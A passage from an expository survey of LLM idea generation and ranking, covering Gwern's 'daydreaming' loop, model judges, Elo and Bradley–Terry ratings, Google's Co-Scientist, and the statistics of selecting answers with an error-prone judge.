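All these methods begin with a topic or problem that somebody has chosen. In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern considered how a model might find ideas when nobody has asked for any. The essay starts from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's question of why no language model seemed to have made a major breakthrough, even though the models had absorbed more knowledge than any person and had tens of millions of users.

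Gwern suggests that models, unlike human researchers, stop learning when their training ends and do nothing until someone gives them a task. People's minds keep working in the background, and a thought about something long forgotten can surface during a walk. Neuroscientists link this mind-wandering to the default mode network, a group of brain regions that become more active when a person is not concentrating on a task.

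Gwern's proposed substitute is a loop that runs continuously:

1. Software draws two concepts at random from a database.
2. A proposer looks for a link that is not obvious, for instance by asking whether the two concepts solve similar problems in different fields, and writes up the most interesting one.
3. A judge, which Gwern calls a critic, scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
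4. The software saves the best results in the database, where later draws can pick them.

The loop might draw the facts that some enzymes need zinc and that some bacteria destroy antibiotics. The proposer could then suggest that zinc helps certain bacteria survive antibiotics, even though no researchers had noticed the effect or asked about it.

### Would the combinations run out?

A database of 10,000 concepts contains about 50 million pairs, and each idea the loop saves adds another 10,000 pairs. Gwern cites Charles Jones's 2021 model of economic growth, in which innovation can continue steadily, or even explode, although people find the easiest ideas first.

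A simplified calculation shows how this is possible. It assumes that the values of ideas follow an exponential distribution, in which very valuable ideas are rare. The expected value of the best of K ideas is then about ln K + 0.58 times that of an average idea. This multiple is 7.5 for a thousand ideas and 14.4 for a million, so searching a thousand times as many ideas less than doubles the value of the best one. But N ingredients have 2^N possible combinations, and the natural logarithm of 2^N is about 0.69N. If the search covers every combination, each new ingredient raises the value of the best idea by the same amount, so progress does not slow down.

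Pairs alone are not enough, because their number grows only as N² and the gain from each new ingredient shrinks. Gwern proposes returning good results to the database, so that later pairs can include ideas that are themselves combinations, and larger combinations build up over time. The calculation also assumes that someone can recognise the best idea, which in the loop depends on the judge.

### The cost and the judge

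Almost all random pairs yield nothing useful. Gwern guesses, based loosely on how people think, that daydreaming might multiply the cost of using a model by up to 20. Gwern does not derive this figure, and suggests in the same passage that a good solution might cost a hundred times as much as an ordinary answer. Drawing only from a user's own field would be cheaper, but it could exclude the distant connections the loop is meant to find. Gwern therefore expects AI companies to run such loops themselves and train cheaper models on the results.

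A more serious problem is that the search is, in Gwern's words, "dangerously self-adversarial". A loop that tries millions of pairs will also find bad ideas that its judge mistakenly accepts. Suppose that one pair in 10,000 yields a useful idea, and that the judge accepts all of these and 1 per cent of the rest. After a million pairs, the database has gained 100 useful ideas and about 10,000 useless ones, and the next round uses them all as knowledge. Gwern suggests that an outside authority might have to check each idea before the software saves it.

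The novelty score is particularly weak. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) found in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* that model judges consistently rated model-written research questions as highly novel, but human experts' ratings contradicted them.

### Attempts to build the loop

The software engineer Sean Goedecke was already working on something similar when Gwern's essay appeared. In *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas*, he describes trying five models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. The models linked almost any ideas, but vaguely. Given fungal networks and touch screens, for instance, they might propose touch screens that use "the networked nature of mycelium", with no detail about what that would look like.

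Even drawing facts at random was difficult, because the models kept returning to a small set when Goedecke asked repeatedly for one. Goedecke solved this by asking Claude Opus for twenty facts about one discipline at a time and combining the lists by hand. Filling the prompt with poetry and prose, to imitate a wandering mind, made no visible difference to the ideas.

Goedecke also found it hard to tell good ideas from bad ones in unfamiliar fields. The results improved when the loop drew only on mechanisms and worked on a specific problem that Goedecke knew well. It then produced a few ideas that seemed new and promising. But the loop now relied on someone to pose a question and an expert to judge the answers, and Gwern had designed it to need neither.

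In *DayDreaming Dagster Pipeline*, a programmer known as zby gave models a set of concepts related to Gwern's essay to see whether they would reinvent its central idea. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in some of their essays. Model judges ranked the essays, and zby advises readers to check the five published ones for themselves. These models could make the connection when someone had already selected the right concepts, but a daydreaming loop would have to find that combination among millions of others.

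Ono Filho's study is the closest to a controlled test of a loop without a task. It used base models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. Each model started from one sentence and had to keep writing for 4,500 tokens. Without intervention, the models soon repeated themselves. Ono Filho built a system to prevent this, with a judge inside the loop and a way to return to earlier material, then removed its parts to see which mattered.

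Most of the improvement came from penalizing repeated words and from inserting a new subject, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name", every few hundred tokens. Adding new subjects raised a separate model judge's ratings for surprise by 1.2 to 1.4 points out of ten compared with the penalty alone. The judge inside the loop and the memory of earlier text added nothing. The test used open-ended prose, not hypotheses, but the result gives some support to Gwern's random draws and none to the judging half of the design.

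The study also gave a small example of the self-adversarial problem. When Ono Filho inserted the same four sentences in rotation, the models often copied their own earlier passages. The judge received only the most recent 600 tokens, so it missed much of the copying and gave the passages credit for surprise and for connecting distant ideas.

### Breakthroughs on questions people asked

Results in mathematics count against Gwern's premise that models had produced no breakthrough. Zitnik and colleagues mention improved bounds on decades-old problems, which came from systems that generate and score many candidates, not from daydreaming. Ono Filho describes two such systems, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, as pairing a language model with a strict evaluator and relying on selection for the rest.

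But people had chosen those problems and decided how to score the answers, so each search had a target from the start. Gwern proposed daydreaming as a way to make discoveries that nobody knows to ask about. Neither Goedecke nor zby reports an independent test of any idea their systems produced.

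## How does the judge rank them?

To rank candidates, a model judge can either score each one separately or compare them two at a time and pick the better one in each pair. A reward model also scores candidates separately, but it usually learns to do so from comparisons that people have made.

### Scoring one candidate at a time

In the simplest format, the judge receives one candidate and a rubric, a list of criteria with a description of what each score means. The judge in the zinc example worked this way. It scored each of the 200 candidates in a separate run and received no information about the others.

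Scores from this format tend to bunch near the top of the scale. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rate 232 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, chosen to cover the full range of quality. The human reviewers' average scores ran from 1 to 10, with a mean of 5.2. The model read only titles and abstracts. It scored 97 per cent of the papers between 6 and 8, and 87 papers shared its highest score. *Before the Action* (2026), a test of how well models find hypotheses, also reports high scores: in scientific fields, 95 to 98 per cent of the judges' ratings were at least 4 out of 5. Its explanation is that because an open question has no single right answer, judges are more willing to say which hypothesis is better than to give either one a low score.

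*A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) shows that the narrower a judge's range of scores, the more two texts must differ in quality before their scores differ. If a judge uses only 6, 7 and 8 for papers whose quality runs from 1 to 10, two papers can be more than two points apart in quality and still get the same score.

A finer scale doesn't solve the problem. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score chatbot answers from 0 to 100 to pick the best of four for each of 5,000 prompts. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, and two thirds of the pairs tied. If four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 but all get the same score, the software has to choose at random, and the expected quality is 0.74. Across all the prompts, the judge's choices achieved only 21 per cent of the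 improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones.

The usual check on a judge, the correlation between its scores and reference scores over all the answers, would not have revealed this. For GPT-5 that correlation was 0.47, but among answers to the same prompt it was only 0.27. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get bad ones, so a judge's scores can correlate with the reference scores overall even if it ranks the answers to each prompt poorly. The lower figure is the relevant one for a generate-and-judge system, because all the candidates answer the same question.

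### Comparing candidates in pairs

Landesberg also showed the same judge 7,000 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each was better. Ties fell from 60 per cent of pairs to 4 per cent, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21 to 61 per cent. Where the separate scores had tied but the reference scores had not, the judge usually made a choice, and it was right 78 per cent of the time. GPT-5 could therefore detect many differences that its separate scores had not shown. But choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four, and pairwise judging did not always help in stricter tests with four answers.

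A stronger model can be worse at giving scores. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two judges on descriptions of situations with known payoffs. The stronger judge ranked the situations more accurately but scored them less accurately, because it gave so many 0s and 9s that half of the pairs tied.

A judge comparing two options does not always choose one. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), judges compared pairs of passages by their relevance to a search query and called 24 to 45 per cent of the pairs ties. When they did choose, they were right at least 85 per cent of the time.

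The judging format can also change the ranking. In *Before the Action*, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked in the top two in head-to-head contests in IT operations, financial analysis and social science, but fell out of the top two in all three when judges used a rubric. The experiment does not show which ranking was right.

Huang and Zhou's results suggest that separate scores discriminate about as well as a tournament of paired comparisons, even though the scores are too high. Discrimination is a judge's ability to rank better candidates above worse ones, whatever scores it gives them. The rank correlation with the human reviewers was 0.42 for separate scores and 0.41 for the tournament. With a pass mark of 6, separate scores rejected 4 per cent of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, while the tournament rejected 66 per cent.

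The tournament lost its advantage when Huang and Zhou repeated the test on all 11,513 scored submissions and set each method's pass mark to reject the same share of papers as the reviewers had. Separate scores then agreed with the reviewers slightly more than the tournament did, and took three model calls per paper instead of 12.5. In practice, a system would have to estimate the share to reject. Neither method was accurate enough to make decisions alone, since rejecting every paper would have been right more often. The best format also varied with the judge model.

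Averaging repeated scores is another improvement that takes little compute. On the smaller set of papers, the average of five scores correlated at 0.48 with the reviewers. The tournament used the same number of calls and reached 0.41.

### The cost of comparing every pair

Comparing every pair in a pool of N candidates takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, so doubling the pool roughly quadruples the number. A Swiss tournament needs far fewer because it has only about log₂ N rounds, each of which pairs candidates with similar results so far. The table gives the number of judge runs each method needs.

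| Candidates | One score each | Swiss tournament | Every pair once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 60 | 300 |
| 200 | 200 | 800 | 19,900 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 499,500 |

These savings can make the ranking less accurate. In Huang and Zhou's main test, the ranking from a Swiss tournament barely correlated with the reviewers' scores (0.08). A tournament with pairs scheduled in advance did better, using 1,160 of the 26,796 possible comparisons.

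*Robin* (2025) describes a drug-discovery system from the research organisation FutureHouse that compares every pair of hypotheses when there are up to 25, and 300 random pairs when there are more. With 200 hypotheses, each would appear in only three comparisons on average. Robin's judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the same hypothesis 88 per cent of the time when it saw the same pair again, while human experts did so 61 per cent of the time. Consistency is useful when each hypothesis gets few comparisons, but a judge can be consistent and still wrong, for example if it always prefers the longer hypothesis.

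Model judges can also show position bias, a tendency to favour whichever candidate comes first or whichever comes second. *ReviewerToo* (2025), which ranks peer reviews written by people and by models, randomises the order of each pair. It also removes names and standardises the formatting so that the judge cannot tell who wrote what. Running every comparison in both orders is a stricter remedy, but it doubles the number of judgements needed.

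### Turning wins into ratings

When candidates play different numbers of matches against different opponents, counting wins is unfair. Arpad Elo's rating system for chess players allows for the strength of the opposition. If candidates A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the match, the software updates A's rating:

new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

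Here S_A is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one result can move a rating. Suppose the enzyme hypothesis, rated 1200, is compared with the pump hypothesis, rated 1400. The expected score of the enzyme hypothesis is 1/(1 + 10^0.5), or 0.24. If it wins and K is 32, it gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, and the pump hypothesis loses the same number. If the pump hypothesis wins, as expected, it gains only about 8 points and the enzyme hypothesis loses the same number.

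A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A smaller K makes ratings steadier but slower to respond. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks chatbots, uses a K of 4. With that K, the enzyme hypothesis would have gained only 3 points.

*SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing models on scientific questions, points out that Elo ratings depend on the order of the matches. Suppose two candidates start at 1200 and each beat the other once. The winner of the first match rises to 1216 and the loser falls to 1184. The loser then wins the second match as a slight underdog, gains 17.5 points, and finishes about three points ahead, even though their records are identical.

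The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, avoids this by using all the results at once. It gives each candidate i a strength β_i and assumes that:

log odds (i beats j) = β_i − β_j

The software then finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely. If one candidate wins three of four matches against another, the odds are three to one, so the estimated difference in strength is ln 3, or 1.10. Elo's formula for expected scores has the same form on a different scale, where this difference is 191 points. *BioDisco* (2025) uses the model to compare systems that generate biomedical hypotheses. It adds a constant to the right-hand side to measure position bias, which is much like home advantage in sport.

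Huang and Zhou consider a Bradley–Terry fit better than Elo for a fixed set of results. But *Tournament of Prompts* (2025) cites research that found Elo more robust for ranking chatbots. Elo is also convenient when new candidates keep arriving, because each result changes only two ratings.

Developers also commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula to train reward models. They collect pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one, and the reward model gives each answer a score r. The predicted probability that the person prefers A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the prediction is 73 per cent. Training adjusts the model to maximise the predicted probability of the recorded choices. The finished model needs only one run per candidate, and its scores can take any value, so ties are rare. But the scores depend on what the training data measure. Huang and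 Zhou mention a judge that Tong and others trained on citation counts, which measure how much attention a paper received, not whether it was right.

### What a rating does not measure

Adding 500 points to every rating would not change any prediction, because the formulas use only the differences between ratings. A rating of 1500 therefore measures a hypothesis only against others in the pool. If all 200 zinc hypotheses were wrong, one would still finish first. If the proposer then added even worse ones, each starting at 1200, a leader rated 1500 would gain about five points for beating the first, and its rating would keep rising with further wins.

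Ratings also reflect the judge's preferences, so a judge that favors detailed mechanisms will give high ratings to hypotheses that include them, whether or not the hypotheses are true. No set of ratings can represent circular preferences, but Huang and Zhou cite research showing that model judges sometimes have them, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

Including something from outside the system can give the ratings a fixed reference point. *Bayes-Entropy Collaborative Driven Agents for Research Hypotheses Generation and Optimization* (2025) describes a system that compares its hypotheses with the abstract of a real paper on the same question and tracks the difference in Elo. This shows whether later hypotheses are gaining on the published one, but a language model still decides every match.

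### One goal through Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist is among the best documented systems that rank hypotheses by tournament. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues introduced it in a 2025 preprint, *Towards an AI co-scientist*. Nature published a later account, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, in May 2026. All the published tests used Gemini 2.0 models.

Their running example is about amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. A scientist asks for a new hypothesis about how phosphorylation of the nuclear pore complex could cause ALS. This complex is a group of proteins that controls what enters and leaves a cell's nucleus, and phosphorylation attaches phosphate groups to proteins, which can change how they work. The software turns the request into a list of preferences, constraints and criteria, such as novelty and feasibility.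 A Supervisor agent then divides the computing time among six specialised agents, each a Gemini model with its own prompts and tools.

The Generation agent searches the web for relevant papers, summarises them and writes the initial hypotheses. It can also simulate a debate among experts and write up the hypothesis that emerges, or look for testable assumptions that would lead to a discovery if true.

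The Reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. A quick review without web search removes hypotheses with obvious flaws, and a fuller one searches the literature to check the reasoning and novelty. A third review breaks the hypothesis into smaller and smaller assumptions and checks each one separately. If an assumption is false but not essential, the hypothesis stays in the pool for later repair. The agent also looks for unexplained results in older papers that the hypothesis could account for, though in the ALS example it found nothing important.

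The Ranking agent runs an Elo tournament in which each hypothesis starts with a rating of 1200. It compares low-ranked hypotheses in a single turn and top-ranked ones through a simulated debate of several turns. It gives new and highly ranked hypotheses priority for matches, and usually pairs similar hypotheses. The Proximity agent measures similarity and groups near-duplicates.

The Evolution agent then writes new hypotheses based on the top-ranked ones. It may combine two of them, simplify one, use the literature to fill a gap, or try something different. It never overwrites an existing hypothesis, so a bad revision does not erase a good original. Each new version has to compete in the tournament.

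The Meta-review agent summarises the faults and arguments that recur in the reviews and debates, and the software adds the summary to the other agents' prompts. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of a proposed ALS drug that cannot pass from the blood into the brain. If only 90 per cent of reviews mention such a problem, the summary can ensure that later reviews cover it. The system therefore improves during a run without further training of the models. At the end, the Meta-review agent writes an overview of the best hypotheses, with suggested experiments.

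The scientist can add hypotheses or reviews at any point and makes the final selection. In a study of leukaemia drugs, an expert took less than an hour to write the goal and about three hours to review the results. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) reports that the system uses most of its computation to check hypotheses.

### Testing the parts separately

An ablation is an experiment that removes or simplifies one part of a system to see what that part contributes. Several of Co-Scientist's ablations used GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice biology, physics and chemistry questions written by experts. In the table, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

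| Part tested | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search for the Reflection agent | Novelty score out of 10 for ideas already published | 6.14 | 2.38 |
| Web search for the Reflection agent | Correctness score out of 10 for ideas known to be correct | 7.4 | 8.46 |
| Web search for the Reflection agent | AUC on GPQA | 0.643 | 0.651 |
| Evolution agent | Precision on GPQA | 70.9% | 75.4% |
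| Evolution agent | System's own quality score for hypotheses | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Meta-review agent | AUC on a data set the team built | 0.521 | 0.597 |
| Meta-review agent | AUC on GPQA | 0.629 | 0.634 |

The novelty result is the clearest. Without web search, the reviewer rated published ideas as fairly new, which would be a serious fault in a system meant to find new hypotheses. But every idea in that test was already published, so the result does not show that the reviewer recognises new ones.

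Gottweis and colleagues also compared two prompts for the Ranking agent. Asking for a scientific debate instead of a simple comparison made the ranking of high-quality hypotheses more accurate and reduced position bias.

The gains were smaller on GPQA, where answers are graded against an answer key. Web search added 0.008 to the AUC and the Meta-review agent added 0.005. The Evolution agent had a more substantial effect, raising precision by 4.5 percentage points. It also raised hypothesis quality from 4.7 to 5.6, but this is weaker evidence because the system itself gave those scores.

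### A system graded by its own tournament

Gottweis and colleagues ran Co-Scientist on 203 research goals, most of them in biomedicine, to find out whether more computation produces better hypotheses. They divided each run into ten equal periods and recorded the highest Elo rating and the average of the top ten ratings among the hypotheses from each period. Both measures rose during the runs, with no sign of levelling off in a closer study of 15 goals.

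Seven biomedical experts had written those 15 goals and supplied their best guesses at the answers. The tournament included these guesses along with hypotheses from five other models, among them OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. Co-Scientist was eventually rated higher than all of them, although o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1 were competitive while using much less computation.

These comparisons are circular, because Gemini models both wrote Co-Scientist's hypotheses and decided the matches. The Evolution agent worked from hypotheses that had already won, and the Meta-review agent gave the other agents feedback on which arguments had succeeded in debates. Later hypotheses therefore drew on information about what the judge ranked highly, which the experts and the other models never received. Ratings would rise if the science improved or if the hypotheses only became better suited to the judge. Gottweis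 and colleagues note that Elo was not the system's direct target and that the rise came from its feedback loops, but those loops carry the judge's verdicts back to the proposer.

The preprint acknowledges that the Elo measure "may favour results with attributes that do not necessarily align with scientists' preferences", or with quality or accuracy. It also calls for more objective measures that are less likely to favour the system's own output.

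GPQA questions have known answers, so they provide a partly independent check on the Elo ratings. Gottweis and colleagues gave Co-Scientist each question from the hardest part of the set as a research goal, then grouped its answers by Elo rating in steps of 50 points. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer to each question was right 78.4 per cent of the time. Differences in question difficulty could have produced the same pattern, so the team also estimated each question's difficulty by having Gemini 2.0 answer it 32 times.

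This is good evidence that the tournament can favour correct answers to hard questions. However, those questions have known answers, so the check cannot show that untested hypotheses about ALS are more likely to be true when they are rated higher.

In a small blind test covering 11 of the 15 goals, the experts who had written those goals ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three other models from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, and the highest average ratings for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09).

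Co-Scientist's average rank was only 0.14 better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking. With 11 goals, chance would typically move that average by about a third of a place in either direction. Four model judges, two from OpenAI and two from Google, also preferred Co-Scientist on the 15 goals. Gottweis and colleagues describe the experts' ratings as subjective and say the evaluations are too small for reliable conclusions.

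Laboratory tests of some of the system's drug and liver-fibrosis proposals also provide evidence from outside the tournament. Experts chose those proposals from the system's highest-ranked candidates, so the tests cannot show whether a hypothesis rated 1600 is more likely to be true than one rated 1300.

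## How much can a judge that makes mistakes achieve?

A judge's mistakes limit what a generate-and-judge system can achieve, no matter how many candidates the proposer supplies. The limit depends on how often the judge errs and how the system makes its final choice. The system can pick any candidate that passes, pick the highest-scoring one, or let several judges vote.

### Picking at random among accepted candidates

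Suppose each candidate is right with probability p. The judge accepts right candidates at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, its false positive rate. The chance that a candidate is right and passes is a = tp, and the chance that it passes at all is s = a + f(1 − p). The system draws N candidates and picks one at random from those that pass. If none pass, it fails.

At least one candidate passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. A share a/s of passing candidates are right, so whichever one the system picks is right with that probability. Multiplying the two gives:

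success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Iyengar (2026) proves this formula, and a version for several proposers, in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so success approaches a/s, the judge's precision. More sampling cannot raise success above this limit, which is 24 per cent for the zinc judge.

On a harder question, p might be 0.01. The table shows the percentage chance of success for a judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.05 and for two improved versions of it.

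| Candidates | Coverage | t = 0.9, f = 0.05 | t = 1, f = 0.05 | t = 0.9, f = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 15.3 | 16.8 | 48.7 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9 | 15.4 | 16.8 | 64.5 |

With ten candidates, the choice of judge hardly matters, because the proposer has usually produced no right answer. With a hundred, the pool contains a right answer 63 per cent of the time, but the system using the first judge picks one only 15 per cent of the time. A judge that never rejects a right answer is barely better. A judge with a tenth of the first judge's false positives raises the system's maximum success rate to about 65 per cent.

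The odds that an accepted candidate is right are p/(1 − p) × t/f. Here they start at 1 to 99, and the first judge multiplies them by 18. Cutting f tenfold improves the odds tenfold, but raising t from 0.9 improves them by at most 11 per cent, because t cannot exceed 1. When right answers are rare, a judge should therefore be strict, even if it rejects some of them.

The formula assumes that candidates for the same question are independent. Iyengar warns that near-duplicates, which language models often produce, could make the formula's predictions wrong, especially for large N. Questions also differ in difficulty, so the formula has to be applied to each question separately before the results are averaged. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved competition mathematics problems 27 per cent of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have given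 96 per cent coverage. Actual coverage was 61 per cent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, measured the effect of a judge's errors by flipping some of a perfect judge's verdicts at random. A small model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 school mathematics problems, and about 21 per cent of the answers were right. The perfect judge found a right answer whenever the 32 included one, which was the case for 77 per cent of the problems. Success fell to 53 per cent when 10 per cent of the verdicts were flipped, and to 29 per cent when 30 per cent were flipped. A judge that checked only whether the answer had the required format did no better than picking at random.

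If 21 per cent of the answers to a problem are right (p = 21 per cent), the formula predicts 70 per cent success when the judge flips one verdict in ten. The measured success rate was lower, at 53 per cent, because right answers to many of the problems were much rarer than 21 per cent. Training the model on the same noisy verdicts did far less harm than using them to select answers, because training averages over many verdicts instead of acting on one.

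### Voting among the answers

A majority vote needs no judge, because the software returns the most common answer. In Hou's test, majority voting got 46 per cent of the problems right, fewer than the judge did with 10 per cent of its verdicts flipped.

Voting also stops improving early. Iyengar reports that on the 128 competition problems, the accuracy of a vote among Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers stayed near 43 per cent while coverage reached 98 per cent. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that coverage is limited only by what the model can ever produce, whereas a vote succeeds only if the model's most common answer is right. More samples identify that answer more reliably but don't change it. If 40 of the 200 zinc hypotheses named the pump and ten named the enzyme, a vote would choose the pump, and would probably do the same with ten times as many hypotheses. Voting also requires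 answers that software can recognise as the same, which is easy for numbers and difficult for explanations.

### Unit tests as judges

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the output. Such tests are fast and objective, but they miss any error that their inputs do not trigger. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) used the original tests from two sets of programming tasks as the judge, then checked the accepted programs with much larger test sets. One false positive, a function meant to return the positive numbers in a list, also cut off everything after the decimal point. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

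Programs from weaker models were more likely to be wrong even after passing the original tests. For many of these models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than the share of tasks that GPT-4o solved at its first attempt, so no number of further attempts would have let them match that result.

Iyengar found that unit tests, like model judges, miss more of a stronger model's errors. On one of the same task sets, the original tests accepted 1.5 per cent of wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31 per cent of those from GPT-4o. A false positive rate measured with one proposer may therefore greatly underestimate the rate for a better one. GPT-4o still had the higher precision because it wrote far fewer wrong programs.

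Iyengar could remove this effect for reward models by adjusting the threshold an answer must pass, which a fixed set of tests doesn't have. When the threshold was the same for two Llama models, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's with 16 of 19 reward models. When he set the threshold separately for each Llama model, so that 90 per cent of its right answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with only nine of the 19.

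### Answers that pass only after many failures

A system can also draw candidates one at a time and stop when one passes. The more candidates fail first, the less likely the passing one is to be correct, even though the judge is the same. Repeated failure is a sign that the question is hard, and on hard questions most candidates that pass are wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues built a simple model of this with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In their model, 58 per cent of tasks are easy and each attempt at them has an 87 per cent chance of being correct, while the rest are hard and each attempt has a 13 per cent chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. The table shows the results in per cent.

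| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard, given that all earlier attempts failed | Share of programs passing at this attempt that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First | 42 | 16 |
| Second | 83 | 42 |
| Third | 97 | 58 |

If the loss from a wrong program equals the gain from a right one, the third attempt does more harm than good, even if computing is free. In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments, the best number of attempts was often below ten. When the loss was four times the gain, the best number was at most five for all four models in their main comparison. When the loss was large enough, the best number was zero.

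*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in mathematics. The researchers took solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted and grouped them by how many attempts the model had needed before the verifier had accepted at least one and rejected at least one. Human experts and two language models then checked the solutions. The table shows the percentage that each considered wrong.

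| Checked by | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28.0 | 35.0 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-based model (32 billion parameters) | 11.8 | 18.4 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.7 | 9.5 | 12.6 |

Nearly half of the solutions in the hardest group were wrong. Both models detected the trend, but one reported about half as many errors as the experts did and the other about a quarter. A second model judge would therefore have missed many of these errors.

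### Picking the highest score

Systems that rank hypotheses usually choose from the top of the list. Reddy and Karmakar calculate what this achieves when the score and the true quality are jointly normal, meaning that both follow bell curves and are related by a correlation r. They measure each in standard deviations from its average. A candidate's quality is then r times its score, plus a remainder that is independent of the score and averages zero. Choosing by score does not favour candidates with a high remainder, so the winner's remainder also averages zero. It follows that:

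expected quality of the winner = r × expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution

If quality is normally distributed, the best of 100 candidates is expected to be 2.51 standard deviations above average, and a perfect judge would pick it. If a judge's scores have a correlation of r = 0.35 with true quality, the candidate it ranks first is expected to be 0.88 standard deviations above average, or at roughly the 81st percentile.

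| Candidates | Winner's expected quality, perfect judge | Winner's expected quality, r = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.13 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.35 |

In this model, the quality of the judge's pick has no upper limit, but it rises slowly as candidates are added. When r is 0.35, the judge needs about 1,300 candidates to do as well as a perfect judge choosing among five. Reddy and Karmakar also give a shortcut for such comparisons, N^(1/r²), but it applies only to extremely large pools, and they advise against using it for practical numbers of candidates. Here it would give about half a million.

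A small loss in the judge's accuracy can cancel the benefit of a large increase in the number of candidates. If r falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the system needs about 700 candidates to match its earlier results with 100. Scannell and Bosley (2016) apply similar reasoning to drug discovery in *When Quality Beats Quantity*. They suggest that laboratory screens and disease models have become, on average, worse at predicting which drugs work in patients, and that even small declines could offset large increases in the number of compounds companies can test.

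Real judges can do much better or worse than their correlation suggests. In one of Reddy and Karmakar's experiments with short computer programs, a judge with a correlation of about 0.50, given 4,096 candidates, achieved only 32 per cent of what a perfect judge did. But model judges with a correlation of about 0.12, given 32 candidates, achieved 74 per cent because they ranked the best answers well, even though they scored the rest poorly. Predictions based on rank correlation were much closer, with a median error of about 4 per cent.

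The top-scoring candidate is also only sometimes a better choice than a random accepted one. Iyengar tested a score that combines many judges and reward models. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, choosing the answer with the top score was right 86 to 93 per cent of the time, compared with about 81 per cent for picking among accepted answers. On the GPQA science questions, it was right about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 49 per cent for using a single judge's verdicts.

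Better ranking methods narrow the gap between accuracy and coverage but don't close it. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026), models chose the best of 128 of their own answers. Scoring the answers in groups of four raised peak accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points over the best earlier method on competition mathematics and reasoning games. Across all six settings, accuracy still levelled off an average of 14.3 points below coverage.

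### The winner's curse

The winning candidate's score usually overstates its quality, an effect economists call the winner's curse. A candidate can come first because it is good or because the judge's error happened to favour it, and the winner of a large pool has usually benefited from both.

If a score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed, a candidate's expected true lead over the average is r² times its lead in score, where r is the correlation between score and true quality. When r is 0.35, the expected true lead is about 12 per cent of the lead in score. Animal breeders use the same relationship to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring.

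Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in systems that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a Qwen model wrote four new versions of its instructions. The software scored them on a small set of questions and kept the best if it beat the current version. If four versions are equally good, the highest score is on average too high by 1.03 times the standard deviation of the errors that differ between versions. For 16 versions, the factor is 1.77.

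Hu and Tang also tested the instructions on 600 questions that the loop never used. When the loop chose instructions using the same 16 questions for many rounds, its final score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points too high. The first rewrite often helped, but only 4 to 39 per cent of later versions were real improvements, so many of the apparent gains were luck.

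Scoring the winner again on fresh questions corrects its reported score but does not improve the choice of winner. Rescoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, although a single estimate was still off by about six points. Over a whole run, none of the stricter rules that Hu and Tang tried for accepting a new version beat keeping the highest scorer.

### When the largest errors decide the winner

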